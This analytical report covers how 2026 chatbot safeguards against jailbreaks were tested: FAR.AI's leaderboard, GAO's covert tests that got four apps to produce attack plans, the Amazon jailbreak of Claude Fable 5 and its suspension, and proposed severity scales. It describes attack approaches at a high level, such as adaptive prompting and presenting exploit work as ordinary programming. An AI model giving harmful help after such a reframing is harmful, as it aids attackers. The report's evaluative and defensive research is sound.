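FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, which stay the same whatever the model answers. An adaptive attack changes over many attempts in response to the target. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because each needs its own long search against a live model, which would cost too much to repeat across so many attacks and requests. Adaptive attacks can break systems that withstand fixed ones. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes how his team of testers found attacks on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards.

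The study also tested models only through their APIs, in chats without tools or multi-step tasks. The companies' apps may have other safeguards, and an agent that can run programs gives an attacker other ways to cause harm.

Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. The people who labeled the 600 answers were not experts in the five domains, and judged only whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to assess. Timm and colleagues cite recent research that found jailbreaks no longer make the most capable models much worse at their tasks, but Anthropic's own tests had more mixed results. The study also did not measure uplift, meaning how much closer the answers would bring someone to a weapon. FAR.AI's count measures how often detailed answers got through, and unlike a severity scale, it gives equal weight to every universal jailbreak.

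The leaderboard also scores only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would come first. This is a concern with Fable 5 because of its wide safety margin. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) addresses the problem with an index that rates 56 models on how often they refuse harmful requests and how often they answer harmless ones of the same type, with more weight on refusals. Its results are for somewhat different systems, though, because Artificial Analysis ran open-weight models without separate safety filters.

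### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published its results together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found combination of the 67 techniques reliably gets usable help in the five domains. FAR.AI describes the standard as a floor, so passing doesn't show that a model is secure. A developer that fails has not matched defenses that its competitors already use and describe publicly.

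FAR.AI wants a common minimum standard for safeguards because someone refused by one model can try another. On this view, strong safeguards on Fable 5 do little good if Grok 4.5 gives the same help for $58. The argument is sound if the second model is capable enough to help the attacker, which the study did not test.

Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defense, including filtering inputs and outputs and monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activations. They note that Anthropic and OpenAI had each spent over a year improving such layers. They also advise developers to test combinations of attack techniques, since a model may resist each one separately but fail when they are combined.

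FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. The standard is more specific than most of the companies' own safety frameworks, and an outsider with an ordinary account can test whether a system meets it. But people could disagree about what phrases such as "readily discoverable" mean, and a developer could pass by training against these 67 techniques while remaining vulnerable to new ones. FAR.AI plans to revise the list as attacks and defenses change.

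Before publication, FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of the study so they could correct factual errors and improve their safeguards. Such disclosure can lead to quick changes. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI describes telling Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that their models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas, such as violent extremism. Newer versions of the models did this much less often, in some cases by more than 50 percentage points.

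### Other comparisons and newer models

The benchmarking group MLCommons instead mainly measures how much worse a system behaves under attack than when it receives the same requests directly (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). In October 2026 it published results for eight open-weight systems, using 264 requests spread evenly over eleven types of harm, from weapons to defamation. Many of these requests are therefore less dangerous than FAR.AI's. The group ran twelve attacks but dropped one from the analysis because of a problem with the automated evaluation.

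The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. Maple and colleagues call the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the resilience gap. The three smaller systems had an average gap of about 21 points. Three of the larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Those systems may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the altered requests. They may also have refused because they recognized the style of a jailbreak, in which case they would also refuse harmless requests written the same way.

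The average rise looks modest next to FAR.AI's results, but the two studies measure different things. FAR.AI looks for any single attack that works on most requests, whereas MLCommons averages over all its attacks. Suppose one of the eleven attacks got an unsafe answer every time and the other ten had no effect. Starting from the 11.08% baseline, the average would be

(100 + 10 × 11.08) ÷ 11 ≈ 19.2%,

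a gap of only about 8 points. An attacker who knew which attack to use would nonetheless succeed on every request. The average is useful for following general progress, but for a determined attacker the best attack matters more.

FAR.AI's graders missed many successful attacks, whereas the language models that judged answers for MLCommons tended to label safe answers as unsafe. MLCommons used the same judges with and without attacks, so some of the error may cancel out of the resilience gap.

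In an earlier version of the benchmark, MLCommons tested 39 systems from leading vendors but did not name them, so outsiders can learn little about particular products from those results. MLCommons keeps its current attacks secret to avoid helping attackers and to stop developers from training on the test, but authorized auditors and trusted researchers can examine the evidence. Some of the benchmark's authors work at companies that develop models, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft, whereas FAR.AI is independent of the companies it ranked.

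Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers two newer models, both released in November. It reports the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards, which for chemical weapons is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These numbers are not comparable with FAR.AI's, because a single break is much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak. They also understate what a persistent attacker could do. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 1.4% chance each time would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

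In August, a separate ranking by the security company F5 (2026) also put Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last. This agreement makes it less likely that FAR.AI's order was just a result of which attacks it chose. But F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* now ranks Grok 4.7 third, so FAR.AI's result for Grok 4.5 is a poor guide to newer versions of Grok.

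## The US Government Accountability Office's covert tests

FAR.AI tested models through their APIs, but most people use chatbots through consumer apps. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, posed as ordinary users of the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok apps and tried to get help planning terrorist attacks. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on November 18, all four provided enough information to plan and carry out an attack, each in under 12 hours.

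### How GAO ran the tests

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked GAO to describe how people could use commercial AI for malicious purposes. After talking with experts, GAO chose two scenarios: building a bomb to cause mass casualties, and attacking the electrical grid to cause economic harm. It identified the four most popular platforms as of April, based on usage statistics, and randomly assigned two to each scenario. GAO calls them Platforms A to D in its results, so readers can't tell which company's product gave which answers.

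Random assignment kept the investigators from giving a platform the scenario they expected it to handle worst. The results still don't allow a comparison between companies, because the investigators tested each platform only once, on a single scenario. Knowing which company ran Platform A would not reveal how the platform would have responded to questions about the grid.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, by the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), describes the method in more detail. The investigators opened individual accounts under invented identities, posing as people with limited knowledge of AI. They started on the free versions and later paid for Claude, Gemini and Grok subscriptions to get higher usage limits. They first tried prewritten prompts from government, nonprofit and academic sources, which failed on all four platforms. Then they improvised, basing each new prompt on the previous answers.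 They planned to stop when a platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it, but every test lasted under 12 working hours.

All four platforms suggested specific targets and a method of attack, and three suggested when to carry it out. Every platform's safeguards responded at some point, but GAO got past them with what it calls common techniques, which it did not publish.

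GAO then checked the plans. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators consulted the commander of a big-city bomb squad. They also spoke to a specialist at an association of electric companies, according to Brinsa, and visited suggested locations, photographed suggested materials in shops and checked whether buying them would alert the authorities. They built nothing and did not verify every step, for reasons of safety and time. GAO uses "viable" to mean that someone could probably carry out a plan based on the answers, though the attack might still fail.

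*Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that the site visits revealed mistakes. One platform put roads in the wrong place, and another overlooked high walls that would hide the targets. An attacker could find such errors by visiting the site. Errors in technical instructions would be harder for a beginner to notice, and GAO relied on its experts to check those. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Kevin Walsh, who directs the agency's IT and cybersecurity audits, said the experts had confirmed that the bombs would detonate and that the attacks on the grid would have an effect.

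### How much four tests can show

A single success is weak evidence of how often a platform gives this kind of help. One success in one test rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates below 5%. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), an automated comparison of news coverage, notes that GAO described its sample as not statistically significant.

The four results together are stronger evidence. If each platform had failed in only 10% of such tests, the chance of four failures in four tests would be 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. It is therefore unlikely that these safeguards were all hard to get past in spring 2026, at least for people with the investigators' skills. The invented users were beginners, but the investigators knew where to find test prompts and how to get around a refusal. GAO acknowledges that the time needed could vary with the user's experience.

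Outside researchers can't repeat the tests because GAO withheld the prompts and the most dangerous answers. Withholding them was responsible, but it means the public has to trust the agency's judgment that the answers were good enough. The companies are better placed to check, since GAO shared its findings with them on request, according to ABC News. In the most informative reply, OpenAI said it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and concluded that three fell short of its current policies, as Brinsa reports.

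Three in 325 is less than 1%, but an attacker may need only a few bad answers, and GAO judged the information as a whole to be sufficient. The three responses may have contained the crucial details. Alternatively, much of the plan may have come from answers that OpenAI's policies allow because each was harmless by itself. In that case, better filtering of single answers would not have helped much, and OpenAI would need to recognize where the whole conversation was heading. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without the transcripts.

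### Monitoring and account enforcement

Governments also test AI systems with the developers' cooperation. OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, and access to its internal monitoring models, according to the news site CyberScoop. Anthropic let US and UK government researchers test its classifiers. *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*, by Rozen and Godoy, describes the expansion of a US program in which government scientists assess unreleased models.

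Testers with this kind of access can learn much more about why a safeguard fails, and the company can fix it before release. But the company knows who the testers are, expects harmful requests from their accounts, and has no reason to suspend them, so the test doesn't show how it would treat a stranger who sent the same requests. Anthropic's 2025 public challenge had a similar gap because the company left out monitoring and rapid response.

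A covert API test can check some of this monitoring, but only for API customers. A covert test of the app covers the product that most people use, including any filters, memory and account rules. It also shows whether the company notices a suspicious user and acts. Private researchers could run such a test too, but with legal risks that a government auditor doesn't face.

GAO's results on this point are less clear than its summary suggests. One row of its results table records whether the platform refused requests, removed information or suspended the account. All four platforms are marked yes, but a single refusal would be enough for a yes. The only suspension Brinsa describes came after testing had ended. Two other companies deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safeguard or an error.

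By then the investigators already had the information. A late suspension can still help, because a real attacker would still have to gather materials, and a company that spots the conversation could alert the police. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO* (2026). This kind of protection was hard to measure in GAO's tests because each one ended as soon as the investigators had a potentially feasible plan. In a longer test, investigators could keep the accounts active for weeks and check whether a suspended user can open a new one.

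Companies had warning signs to act on. Walsh described discussing with one company the more than 300 prompts GAO had sent it. By the company's count, its model refused about a third, gave harmless answers to another third, and steered the user toward something less harmful in other cases. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" Walsh said, according to FedScoop. But roughly 100 refusals in less than 12 hours are also a reason to look closely at an account.

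How quickly a company should act on such signs depends on how many honest users produce them. A novelist or a security guard might also ask about bombs and get several refusals. A fair test of enforcement would therefore include some covert accounts with innocent purposes, to see how many the company suspends.

Covert tests could also measure what share of misuse a company catches, which the companies' own reports don't show. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), for example, describes operations by hackers that the company identified and disrupted over six months, but the company can't count the ones it missed. An agency that opens 100 accounts and misuses them all knows how many there were to catch. GAO had only four accounts, one of which was suspended. Even if all four companies had the same suspension rate, that result would be consistent with a rate anywhere from about 1%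 to 81%.

### Whether the chatbots made an attack easier

GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new. Its claim is that the platforms assembled it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months," as the agency's summary page puts it. This is a claim about uplift. One way to express it is

uplift = P(viable plan | chatbot and other tools) − P(viable plan | other tools alone).

GAO's tests help estimate only the first probability. To estimate the second, the agency would have needed a comparison group of people with similar skills who tried to make the same plans using books and ordinary web search. The organizers would assign people to the two groups at random and give them the same deadline. Experts would then grade the plans without knowing which group had produced them. To support a claim about speed, the organizers would also record how long each person took.

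Without the comparison, "weeks or months" is an estimate, and the result could go either way. Perhaps most people in the comparison group would give up or produce plans with fatal mistakes. The chatbots would then provide a large uplift even though every fact was already public, because many people can't find the facts and fit them together on their own. But the comparison group might have a viable plan by the second day, since people planned bombings long before chatbots existed and choosing a target in a major city doesn't require AI.

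Even a large reduction in planning time might not lead to many more attacks if obtaining materials and avoiding the police take most of an attacker's effort. The evidence from real cases is mixed. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada. It also reports that, according to Anthropic, users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with help from the company's model. These cases don't show what the same people would have done without AI.

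The lack of a comparison group doesn't weaken GAO's finding about safeguards. The platforms refused many of the requests, so their developers evidently meant to withhold this help, but the investigators got it anyway.

### Why the result is compatible with FAR.AI's

In July, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, although GAO had obtained attack plans from Claude and ChatGPT a few months earlier. This may be partly because the models changed, as Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, after GAO's tests. But both results could also be true of the same model.

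FAR.AI counted an attack only if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. GAO needed only enough information for one plan and could keep trying after every refusal. A model that gave harmful help in 1% of its answers would pass FAR.AI's test, but it would probably give a persistent user several harmful answers over a few hundred prompts.

FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, whereas GAO's investigators succeeded only after they began adapting their prompts to the models' answers. GAO's prewritten prompts failed even on Gemini and Grok, for which FAR.AI later found hundreds of working attacks. This may be because GAO took its prompts from existing sources, while FAR.AI rewrote known techniques to get around the companies' patches.

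FAR.AI's requests were obviously harmful or asked for technical details with few legitimate uses. Planning an attack also involves maps, schedules and shopping, and a filter that blocked all questions about those would make a chatbot useless. So FAR.AI's result is good evidence that the strongest safeguards resist ready-made attacks, but it doesn't show that they would stop someone working patiently toward a single goal.

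### The companies' and lawmakers' responses

FedScoop reports that all four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, OpenAI acknowledged that work remains, and SpaceXAI said it was working to make each new model safer. These assurances are plausible, given how often the companies release new models, but GAO has not published a second round of tests. It could check them by repeating the same procedure on the current apps.

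Anthropic gave the most critical reply. It did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings, according to Mascaro. It also objected to comparing the models. The company said it "designs safeguards on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated" and therefore uses several layers. This design is sensible but only partly answers GAO, whose investigators got what they wanted despite facing all the layers of a consumer product at once.

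Walsh said the tests show that "these products are not fully in the control of the companies" that run them. He thinks current AI can't work out the motive behind a question. Human experts often can't tell from text alone either, which is one reason to judge users by their behavior over time as well as by each request.

Hassan said that "the AI public safety threat is no longer theoretical" and that an attack planned with AI is only a matter of time unless Congress acts. GAO's tests support her concern about safeguards more than her prediction, because they did not measure whether AI makes attacks more likely. Hassan is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee from January 2027, and told reporters one of her first hearings will cover AI risks and ways to improve safety.

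## The Amazon report on Claude Fable 5 and the suspension that followed

Five months before GAO published its results, a jailbreak report by Amazon researchers led Anthropic to disable its two newest models for everyone, about a day after Amazon called the White House.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They have the same weights, but only vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a program for defenders of critical software, could use Mythos 5, the less guarded version. Anthropic tested the unguarded model on flaws in an older version of the Firefox browser with some of its defenses removed. The model wrote a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the company's best public model until then. Anyone who got fully past Fable 5's safeguards would have had the unguarded model's abilities.

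### What testers found before the release

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, company teams, private firms and the US and UK governments attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, which here means one that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* lists the results of the outside tests:

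| Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a specific, simpler task |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| 10a Labs | 20 hours trying to create ransomware | Failed |
| Unnamed partner | 30 publicly known techniques, one request at a time | No harmful answers |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days with an earlier version of the safeguards | Exploited a Firefox flaw |
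| UK AI Security Institute | A short test of the final version | A jailbreak for single requests within hours, extended to some multi-step actions in about two days, but no complete long attack |

10a Labs and Trajectory Labs tested the safeguards on Opus 4.8, not on the stronger model. The UK institute warned that its results were interim and that the time it took does not measure how robust the safeguards are.

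In one of Anthropic's own tests, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts to build exploits, but only after an average of 27 turns, so a user could have gotten some work out of the model before the block. Overall, the tests support the claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but also show that narrower ones existed. Most of the tests involved requests for help with obvious attacks, whereas Amazon's researchers found a gap in a less clear-cut area, where security work overlaps with ordinary programming.

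### How the government took the models offline

On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials about its researchers' report. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, but did not explain the threat.

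At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the government had never before used export control powers to restrict an AI model.

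The administration said the jailbreak report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". One official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos's level. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of dismissing the problem and said the company could have avoided the controls by fixing the flaw or pausing access.

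Because Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, the government had reason to take any bypass seriously. But Anthropic said that the government gave no reasons in the directive and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a single, narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had also told the government about the planned release several times, and a source close to the company said officials had not objected.

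### What the researchers had shown

The most detailed public account comes from Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security and creator of Microsoft's first bug bounties. Anthropic asked her to review Amazon's report (Fortune, 2026), and she believes she was the only outside expert to have read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems, but dealt with them when the researchers presented the job as ordinary programming. The researchers then turned the model's output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps.

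Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a slightly different account of the findings, in which the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Both descriptions may be accurate, because testing a repair often means trying to trigger the original flaw, and a script that does this can look much like a demonstration of an attack.

Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same work. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos.

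This is a good argument about the examples in Amazon's report, but it is weaker evidence about the technique. Anthropic called the flaws relatively simple, so it isn't surprising that weaker models could find them. The same technique might have worked on much harder flaws, or the classifiers might have blocked those attempts. To find out, testers would need to try the technique on problems that Mythos 5 can solve and weaker models can't. Anthropic's Firefox results suggest that many such problems exist. Neither Anthropic's posts nor Moussouris's account mentions such a test.

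Moussouris objected more broadly that Amazon's researchers had not bypassed anything, because finding flaws, fixing them and testing the fixes is what defenders do every day. In her view, removing this ability would make the model worse at defense, while attackers could turn to foreign and open-weight models. She had seen export controls cause similar harm. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement, restricted "intrusion software" so broadly that the rules also covered work such as reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. She later served in the US expert group that helped win exemptions for defensive work.

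Moussouris told *The Atlantic*, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic was not paying her, but Anthropic did choose her as a reviewer, and nobody with the opposite view has published a comparable account. Techzine reports that more than a hundred security experts signed a letter calling on the government to lift the ban. Moussouris, who also signed, wrote that the other signatories had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is evidence of how much defenders value the models, but not of what the researchers found.

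### Whether it was a jailbreak

Anthropic had already had one dispute of this kind that week. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker's claim to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch, which the company rejected. In July, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
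|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Creating ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, or finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow in many cases, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow, apart from some accidental blocks |

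Most of what Moussouris describes belongs in the last two rows. Anthropic calls a jailbreak "minor" if it gets a response that the classifiers would have blocked only as part of the safety margin. It distinguishes minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behavior, and from universal ones. It classifies all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor.

Anthropic says that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, so its classifiers arguably should have stopped the exploit demonstration, even for a simple flaw. The demonstration is weak evidence of danger if Haiku 4.5 can write it too, but it may still be evidence that the safeguard failed.

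By the usual definition, Amazon found a jailbreak, because Fable 5 refused a task and then did much the same task under another description. The technique was also easy, which seems to contradict the system card's claim that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult". Anthropic can answer that the claim was about getting dangerous help, and that the safety margin exists so that small failures do no harm. That reading is reasonable, but according to the system card, the safeguards are also meant to block dual-use work. The July list makes the claim easier for outsiders to test because it specifies which responses count as serious failures.

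### Amazon's interests

Anthropic did not employ Amazon's researchers, but Amazon was not a neutral tester. It is a major investor in Anthropic, sells access to Claude through its cloud service, takes part in Project Glasswing and develops its own AI models.

Amazon stood to lose money as an investor and reseller if Fable 5 went offline, which makes it less likely that it exaggerated the problem to hurt Anthropic, but it might have gained as a competing developer. It also had cloud customers to protect from cyberattacks. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks, which could suggest that officials asked first. Axios' sources, however, said that Amazon made the call.

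Amazon's motives matter little in judging whether the technique worked, because Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and later built a classifier to block it. They matter more in judging how serious the problem was and why Amazon took it to the White House. Few other testers could have reached senior officials in one evening. An independent researcher with the same finding would probably have had to send it to Anthropic and wait.

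CNAS says officials received reports of jailbreaks by researchers at several companies besides Amazon, but Anthropic understood that the government had seen only one. If several teams had independently found a way past the safeguards, that would be strong evidence that it was easy to do, but calls from companies passing on Amazon's report would add no evidence.

### The repair

The government lifted the controls on June 30. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Some US organizations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on June 26. Fable 5 returned worldwide from July 1 with a new classifier.

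Anthropic says that this classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and that the answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which partly supports Moussouris's warning that any fix would make the model less useful for defense.

Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests the classifier flags. Even a small increase could affect many users, because harmless coding requests vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose that 100 of every million coding requests use the technique, and that a classifier blocks 99 of those along with 1% of the rest. It would block 99 attacks and 9,999 harmless requests, so about 99% of the blocked requests would be harmless. Unless Anthropic also publishes the rate of false alarms, readers can learn little from the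 99% success rate about whether the repair was worthwhile.

Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says the researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Poireault (2026) also attributes this verdict to Anthropic in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic gives no figures and does not describe CAISI's attacks, so the public can't tell how demanding the test was.

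If Anthropic's summary is accurate, government testers thought highly of the same safeguards over which the Commerce Department had restricted the model. Both judgments could be defensible, since strong safeguards can still have a gap. But CAISI's view of the original version would have been most useful before the department issued its directive.

### Why blocking one technique is not enough

Anthropic trained the new classifier to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. A high success rate on that behavior shows that the training worked, but it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a different technique. Such a technique could get past the classifier every time without changing the 99% figure.

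Tests of GPT-5.5 show how much the choice of attacks can matter. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for it within six hours in April 2026, whereas FAR.AI later found none with its fixed attacks. The results may also differ partly because OpenAI improved the safeguards in between or because the two groups defined "universal" differently.

A thorough re-test after a repair would repeat the original technique, then try variations the developer hasn't seen. Testers would also spend a fixed amount of time trying unrelated attacks against both the old and new safeguards. If the new safeguards were better only at resisting the reported technique, the developer would have fixed a single gap.

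The July results announced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* provide some of this evidence, because FAR.AI tested Fable 5 after the repair. But FAR.AI had no results from before the repair, so its study can't show whether the new classifier made Fable 5 harder to break in general.

Anthropic also opened a HackerOne program for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said it would create a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. The program is unpaid, unlike the company's earlier contests, according to Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. It requires no nondisclosure agreement and lets researchers publish in coordination with the company, but it covers only a narrow range of findings. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. He writes that AI companies listen to such reports but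 dispute how severe the findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software companies share a system for rating flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). When Amazon reported its findings, jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with its Glasswing partners. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

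Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level results, or a large speedup for experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
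- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks, while one that a trusted tester keeps confidential scores 0.

The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. Reviewers can't lower this level, but they can raise it if they think the formula underestimates the danger, for example when the developer has no quick way to fix the problem. If the capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is.

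Suppose a tester spends months on specialist work and finds a jailbreak that gets a model to uncover one critical, previously unknown flaw in software that runs on millions of servers. The tester reports it only to the developer. A year later, the flaw is public and ordinary scanners detect it.

| | Before the flaw is public | After scanners can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 0 |
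| Breadth | 0, because it works on one flaw | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | High, if the technique works on the first try | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0, because the tester kept it confidential | Not scored |
| Severity | Set by the total, and reviewers could raise it because the flaw is critical and widespread | CJS-0 |

The CJS scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to the danger at a given time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that revealed it in December 2021, before other tools could find it, would have been severe, but one that revealed it today would score 0, even though the model would do the same thing in both cases. A CJS-0 result therefore doesn't mean that the safeguard worked.

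To avoid creating new dangers, careful testers often use flaws that are already public or that they planted themselves, as Amazon's researchers did. If the flaws are also simple, other models will be able to find them, and the capability gain will be 0. On Anthropic's account of Amazon's report, the finding would be CJS-0 for this reason. The technique may still work on flaws that no other model can find. Reviewers could check for this by keeping a private set of difficult planted flaws and trying every reported technique on them.

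The baseline also depends on other companies. In June, Anthropic predicted that competitors could release models as capable as Mythos, with fewer protections, within six to twelve months. Once they do, the same jailbreak of Fable 5 will score lower even if Anthropic fixes nothing. The lower score correctly measures added danger, since an attacker could use the other model instead. But if every company reasons this way, the least protected of the leading models will set the standard for all of them.

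### Other scales, and who should set them

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes an older system that rates a technique as more severe if it works on models from many companies. Anthropic's scale rates a finding as less severe if other models already provide the same help. These criteria don't contradict each other, because the first concerns how widely a technique works and the second concerns what it adds. But a technique that unlocked the same ability in ten models at once could be rated very serious under 0DIN's system and trivial under Anthropic's if reviewers counted the other nine models as existing tools.

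CNAS proposes four slightly different criteria: how universal a jailbreak is, how dangerous the unlocked content is, how widely the technique could spread, and "depth". Depth is whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task by an AI agent. This criterion would have helped describe the UK institute's pre-release result, which covered single requests and some multi-step actions but not complete attacks. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth.

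In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, proposed its own scale modeled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) lists the scale's criteria as capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match Anthropic's first three axes. Discoverability is not a separate criterion, although ease of deployment could include it. A rating without discoverability would be more stable, because it wouldn't jump when someone posts a technique online. But developers need to know when that happens, because a fix becomes much more urgent.

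A forum of leading developers can get a scale widely adopted, and its members know better than anyone how jailbreaks work. But they all benefit from low scores, which make their products look safer and reduce the risk of another shutdown. Rivalry might limit the bias toward low scores when members score a jailbreak of one company's model, but not when they write rules that apply to all of them.

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency assess jailbreaks. They would receive new reports, reproduce the attacks, try them on models from across the industry and judge how dangerous they are. Government scientists have less commercial interest in the result than developers do, and can examine material that is too dangerous to publish. In the Fable 5 case, however, officials acted before anyone had made such an assessment. One person familiar with the episode described the outcome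 to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

A third possibility is for a nonprofit to own the jailbreak scale. Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounties, notes that CVSS belongs to one, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. Developers, security researchers and governments could all help write the jailbreak scale. CAISI or another outside laboratory could then score individual findings and publish its reasons without revealing the techniques.

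Having someone other than the developer do the scoring matters more than the exact choice of axes. The main disagreement in June was about capability gain. A laboratory could have started to measure that by giving Amazon's test code to a few weaker models. Anthropic had already done a first version of that comparison by the evening it shut down Fable 5.

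## Checking which model an API is serving

Anthropic announced the classifier it added to Fable 5 in July 2026, so testers knew that their June results came from an older system. Testers often get no notice of a change. A company that runs a model for customers can swap it for a smaller one, compress it, train it further or change its system prompt (hidden standing instructions) without changing the model's name in the API. Earlier safeguard results may then no longer apply.

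In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a way for anyone with an ordinary account to test whether an API's answers differ from those of a given model. In summer 2024 they audited 31 endpoints (each one provider's service for one model) that supposedly served Meta's open-weight Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed measurably from those of the weights Meta had published.

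### Comparing two sets of answers

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies of the same model often answer a question differently. A tester therefore has to compare many answers. The null hypothesis is that for every prompt *x* in the test, each possible answer *y* has the same probability from the API as from a trusted reference copy:

P(y | x) = Q(y | x),

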